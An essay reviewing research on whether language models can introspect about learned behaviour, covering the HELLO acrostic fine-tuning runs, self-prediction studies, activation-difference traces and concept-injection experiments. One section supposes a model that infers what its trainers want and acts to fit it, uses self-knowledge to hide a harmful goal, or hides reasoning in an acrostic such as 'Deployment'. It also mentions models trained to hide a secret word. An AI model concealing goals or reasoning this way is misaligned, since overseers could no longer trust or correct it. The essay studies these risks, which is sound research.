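None of this contradicts the risk experiment. Always taking the gamble is a simple pattern, like HELLO, and should be much easier for a model to report than a rate that varies from subject to subject. But Vaugrante and colleagues did not include the control question about AI agents in general. A misaligned GPT-4.1 might have rated any AI system as harmful, much as the risk-seeking models judged Lucy.

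Models also have trouble identifying themselves. In a quick experiment for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without a system message. The models correctly named their family but not their tier or version. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that 38 of 102 models named a different model on at least one prompt. A model's training may never have included its version name, so these failures are weak evidence about whether models can describe learned behavior.

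In Variengien's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of general ability, although both had presumably been trained on huge numbers of difficult tasks. Variengien suspects that models' descriptions of themselves come more from text about earlier models than from their own behavior. If so, Flowers's model more likely compared itself with ordinary English than with GPT-4o in particular.

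### Why it would matter

Ingebretsen cares about these results for safety reasons. Ideally, an AI system simply behaves well, but one that can identify the goals its trainers are trying to instill might instead act in whatever way it predicts would fit them. The two kinds of system could look identical during training.

Betley and colleagues think a model that can describe its own policies might reveal a harmful goal that nobody intended to teach it, but could also use that knowledge to hide the goal. A commenter on rife's post worried more specifically that a model could hide its reasoning in an acrostic, with the first letters spelling something like "Deployment" instead of "HELLO".

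Ingebretsen's concern applies only if a model, besides describing itself correctly, infers what its trainers wanted and acts on that inference. Flowers and rife did not test for this, and neither did Betley and colleagues, whose models only had to report what they had learned to do.

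## Whether a correct self-description shows introspection

A model can describe itself correctly without introspecting, for example by guessing well or by reading its own reply. Introspection here means reporting on one's own states or dispositions by a route that depends on those states, not on outside clues. The case that the HELLO model did this has four steps:

1. Nobody told the model the rule. The training examples followed it without stating it, and so did everything in the conversation.
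2. The conversation did not reveal the rule before the model named it.
3. The model therefore got the rule from what fine-tuning had changed inside it.
4. Getting the rule that way is introspection.

Step 1 is well supported, at least for rife's run, because rife published the form of the data and OpenAI said its service added nothing.

Step 2 is the weakest. Flowers's model had already written H, E and L as first letters when it named the pattern, and rife's had written H and E in reply to a "hello". Even if these letters are only hints, Ackerman's untuned GPT-4o named HELLO and HOWDY from similar hints when told to observe its first letters.

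A weaker form of step 3 still holds. Untuned GPT-4o never guessed HELLO when rife gave it only the system message, so the fine-tuned weights probably made some difference. But they may have affected the answer only through the text, by making the model start its lines with the right letters, which it then read as any other reader could.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey requires a self-description to be accurate, to change if the state it describes changes, and to be influenced by that state internally rather than through words the model has already written. The HELLO answer was accurate, but rife never got a model trained on another word to name that word, which would have been the obvious way to show that the description changes with the state. Nobody can rule out that the state influenced the answer through the initials of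 the lines the model had already written.

Lindsey's last requirement is relevant to step 4. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a model more likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model naturally begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The answer is right, but the model had not represented its own state before finishing the sentence. Lindsey therefore requires a metacognitive representation, meaning an internal representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about love". rife's model may have answered in the same way. Once it had written that every line starts with the next letter in some word, a learned tendency to produce "Hello" would have been enough to finish the sentence.

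### Whether the model knows more than an observer

A model has privileged access if it knows something about itself that an observer with the same text could not learn. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for this in *Looking Inward* (2025, first released in 2024). They fine-tuned one model, M1, to predict properties of its own replies, such as the second character or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They then fine-tuned a different model, M2, on the same facts about M1. If M1 still predicts its own behavior on new questions better than M2 can, it presumably has a source of information that M2 lacks. With Llama-3-70B as M1 and GPT-4o as M2, M1's advantage was 17 percentage points.

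Another explanation, given in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), is that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each one better at predicting itself, without introspection. That paper tested whether a model predicts itself better than a model with nearly identical knowledge does, and concluded that the models it tested failed to introspect.

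Even in the original experiment, self-prediction failed on tasks that required reasoning over long outputs, such as writing a story. GPT-4o could not beat a simple baseline at predicting the third word of its own reply. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by simulation, internally computing its reply and then the property it was asked about. To find HELLO this way, a model would have to simulate five lines and pick out their initials before writing any of them. That seems well beyond GPT-4o's ability, given its failure to predict the third word. If the HELLO model had any internal access to its pattern, it more likely used a stored rule than a simulated reply.

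However, a stored rule doesn't meet their definition of introspection, which excludes any fact that a stronger model could report if it had M1's training data. Anyone who reads ten HELLO replies has a good chance of spotting the acrostic. Similarly, Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than one a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, and checking the initials of ten short replies takes very little computation.

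By these standards, the HELLO model would not be introspecting even if it named the word before writing a single letter. I think these standards are too strict for this case. The model can't reread its ten examples during the conversation, so it is fairer to compare it with an observer who has seen only the conversation. The runs do not show that the model has an advantage over that observer either, but a better-designed run could.

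### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not enough. They require that nobody can solve the task from cues in the input, and that the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing", rather than merely using them. A model that labels a film review as negative relies on its internal states, but nobody takes this to show that it is introspecting on them.

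Flowers's run and rife's runs without the greeting fail the first condition because the initials of their lines had begun to spell HELLO. The published transcript fails it more clearly because it includes the greeting. ht0324's 30-example model also followed the pattern, so its answer had begun to spell the word too, unless it named HELLO in its opening line.

None of the runs tests the second condition. If the HELLO model has a representation that it uses to choose first letters, it might use the same representation to name the word when asked. A model that represents the fact that it has this habit would give the same answer. Asking for the name of the pattern therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of model, and a test would need a situation in which they would answer differently.

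The second condition is demanding, and some philosophers would not require it. On one view, people know their own minds largely by inference, using the same methods they use to understand others. A model that noticed the first letters of its lines and concluded that it writes acrostics would then have ordinary self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues set this view aside because its standard is easier to meet and is not what motivates claims that models have introspective awareness.

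Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to earlier experiments in which researchers labeled sentences according to a model's internal activations, showed the model some labeled examples and asked it to label new sentences. Those researchers had taken success as evidence that the model could read its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input alone, before the model had processed it, and these classifiers matched or beat the model. They also made labels that still came from the activations but no longer matched anything meaningful in the sentences. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

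In a related experiment, the labels measured the conflict between a fact the model remembered and a false one in the prompt, such as Paris versus Rome as the capital of France. A classifier that saw only two names from the prompt again did at least as well as the model. Ackerman's informal controls similarly suggest that a correct description of the HELLO pattern need not come from introspection.

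### One learned direction behind both behavior and answer

These objections concern the evidence from conversations. Research on the internals of fine-tuned models gives a better idea of what introspective knowledge of the HELLO pattern might consist of.

LoRA, the method that ht0324 attributed to Flowers, adds a trained correction to the output of a layer with weight matrix W. For an input x, the layer computes

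h = Wx + (α/r) B(Ax)

where A and B are the trained matrices, r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. At rank 1, A has a single row and B a single column. Ax is then just a number, so the correction always lies along the same direction, B, and only its size and sign depend on the input.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* reports that a rank-1 adapter in one layer did nearly as well as rank-32 adapters in every layer. A steering vector, an even simpler change, also worked. It is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations whatever the input, and the researchers trained it only to make the example behavior more likely. The table gives the share of answers that a grader classified as self-aware.

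| Trained behavior | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Rank-32 adapters, all layers | Steering vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 figures are for the best single layer, so they are slightly inflated. Still, if one fixed vector can produce both the habit and the description of it, the model may not need a separate ability to inspect itself. A vector that stands for something like "risk" could make the model take gambles and also say "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and neither had much effect on the other task, which is also evidence against a general faculty of self-knowledge.

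*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that such a change can be present before the model does anything related to its training. The researchers ran models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before), at token j

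They then translated the difference into the words most associated with it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the text had nothing to do with finance. An AI agent with access to these readings was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. The study covered 33 models, including six trained to hide a secret word while giving hints about it.

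The researchers attribute these traces to overfitting on examples that all share one concept. Flowers's and rife's examples did too, since every reply spelled HELLO whatever the topic. Fine-tuning may therefore have left a trace of "hello" in the model's activations, present even while it read the question. In that case, the model could have produced the word before writing the first line, and the initials would only have made it more likely.

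Nobody has tested this for the HELLO model, and only OpenAI could. The models in the study were smaller, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and had learned topics, false facts or hidden words. A spelling habit might leave a different kind of trace, because the model could learn to begin the third line with L without activating the word "hello".

If there was a trace, whether it made the model's answer introspective depends on how strictly we define introspection. The answer would depend on the model's own state, which an observer who had read only the conversation would not know. But the same learned concept would shape both the acrostic and the answer, as in the "love" example, and the model would not need to represent that it had the concept. The forum post *Introspection in LLMs* also excludes recall of a stored memory about oneself and requires the model to construct the self-representation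 on the spot. I would call this case behavioral self-awareness and reserve "introspection" for something stronger.

A trace of the word "hello" would also explain only half of rife's transcript. The model said that every line starts with the next letter, and a trace of the word does not by itself include that rule. Either fine-tuning stored the rule in a form the model could put into words, or the model worked it out from the H and the E.

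### Concept injection

To test whether a model can detect its own states, researchers now often create the state themselves. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares this technique, concept injection, to targeted neurosurgery. In one of Lindsey's examples, the researchers recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. They added the difference to the model's activations during a new conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting.

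In this design, the researchers know which concept they injected, and the visible text is the same with and without the injection. If the model's first words differ between the two conditions, the difference must come from its activations. In the HELLO runs, by contrast, fine-tuning changed both the weights and the visible initials, so the model's answer alone can't show which of the two it came from. Trials without an injection also show how often a model claims to notice an injected concept when there is none, a rate that nobody measured for HELLO.

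Even at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found lower default rates in the open-weight model Gemma3-27B, which at one strength detected 10.8% of injections and both detected and named 4.6%, with no false alarms. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, these rates rose to 63.8% and 24.1%, but false alarms rose to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) found that a Qwen model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt accurately explained how introspection in AI could work. Some models can apparently detect more injections than they normally report.

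*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced a model's detection of an injected concept to a two-stage circuit. Some internal features respond to the disturbance soon after the injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no when asked whether it detects one. Naming the concept relies on largely separate machinery and is less impressive, since adding a "bread" vector late in the model's computation can make it say "bread". A model that names HELLO may be doing only the naming, which is the easier part.

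The circuit appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, but not after supervised fine-tuning on example replies. Ten HELLO examples are therefore unlikely to have created such a circuit. GPT-4o might already have had one from its earlier training, but the ability to notice a sudden disturbance may not be the same as the ability to describe a lasting habit.

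Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are detecting injections. They added trials where they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may be detecting only that something is unusual. Even a perfect score would not meet the second condition, because a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large.

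*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tries to get closer to that condition by asking models whether a disturbance occurred and where in the text it was. When the researchers switched off a gate inside the model, supplying the location was not enough to make the model report it, so the model was not just translating the location into words, as happens in the "love" example. But a simple alarm could work like a gate too, so the result does not settle whether the model represents its own state.

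In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this work, repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The most likely candidates for real introspection are models that only their developers can examine. Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with that access to show that those models are different.
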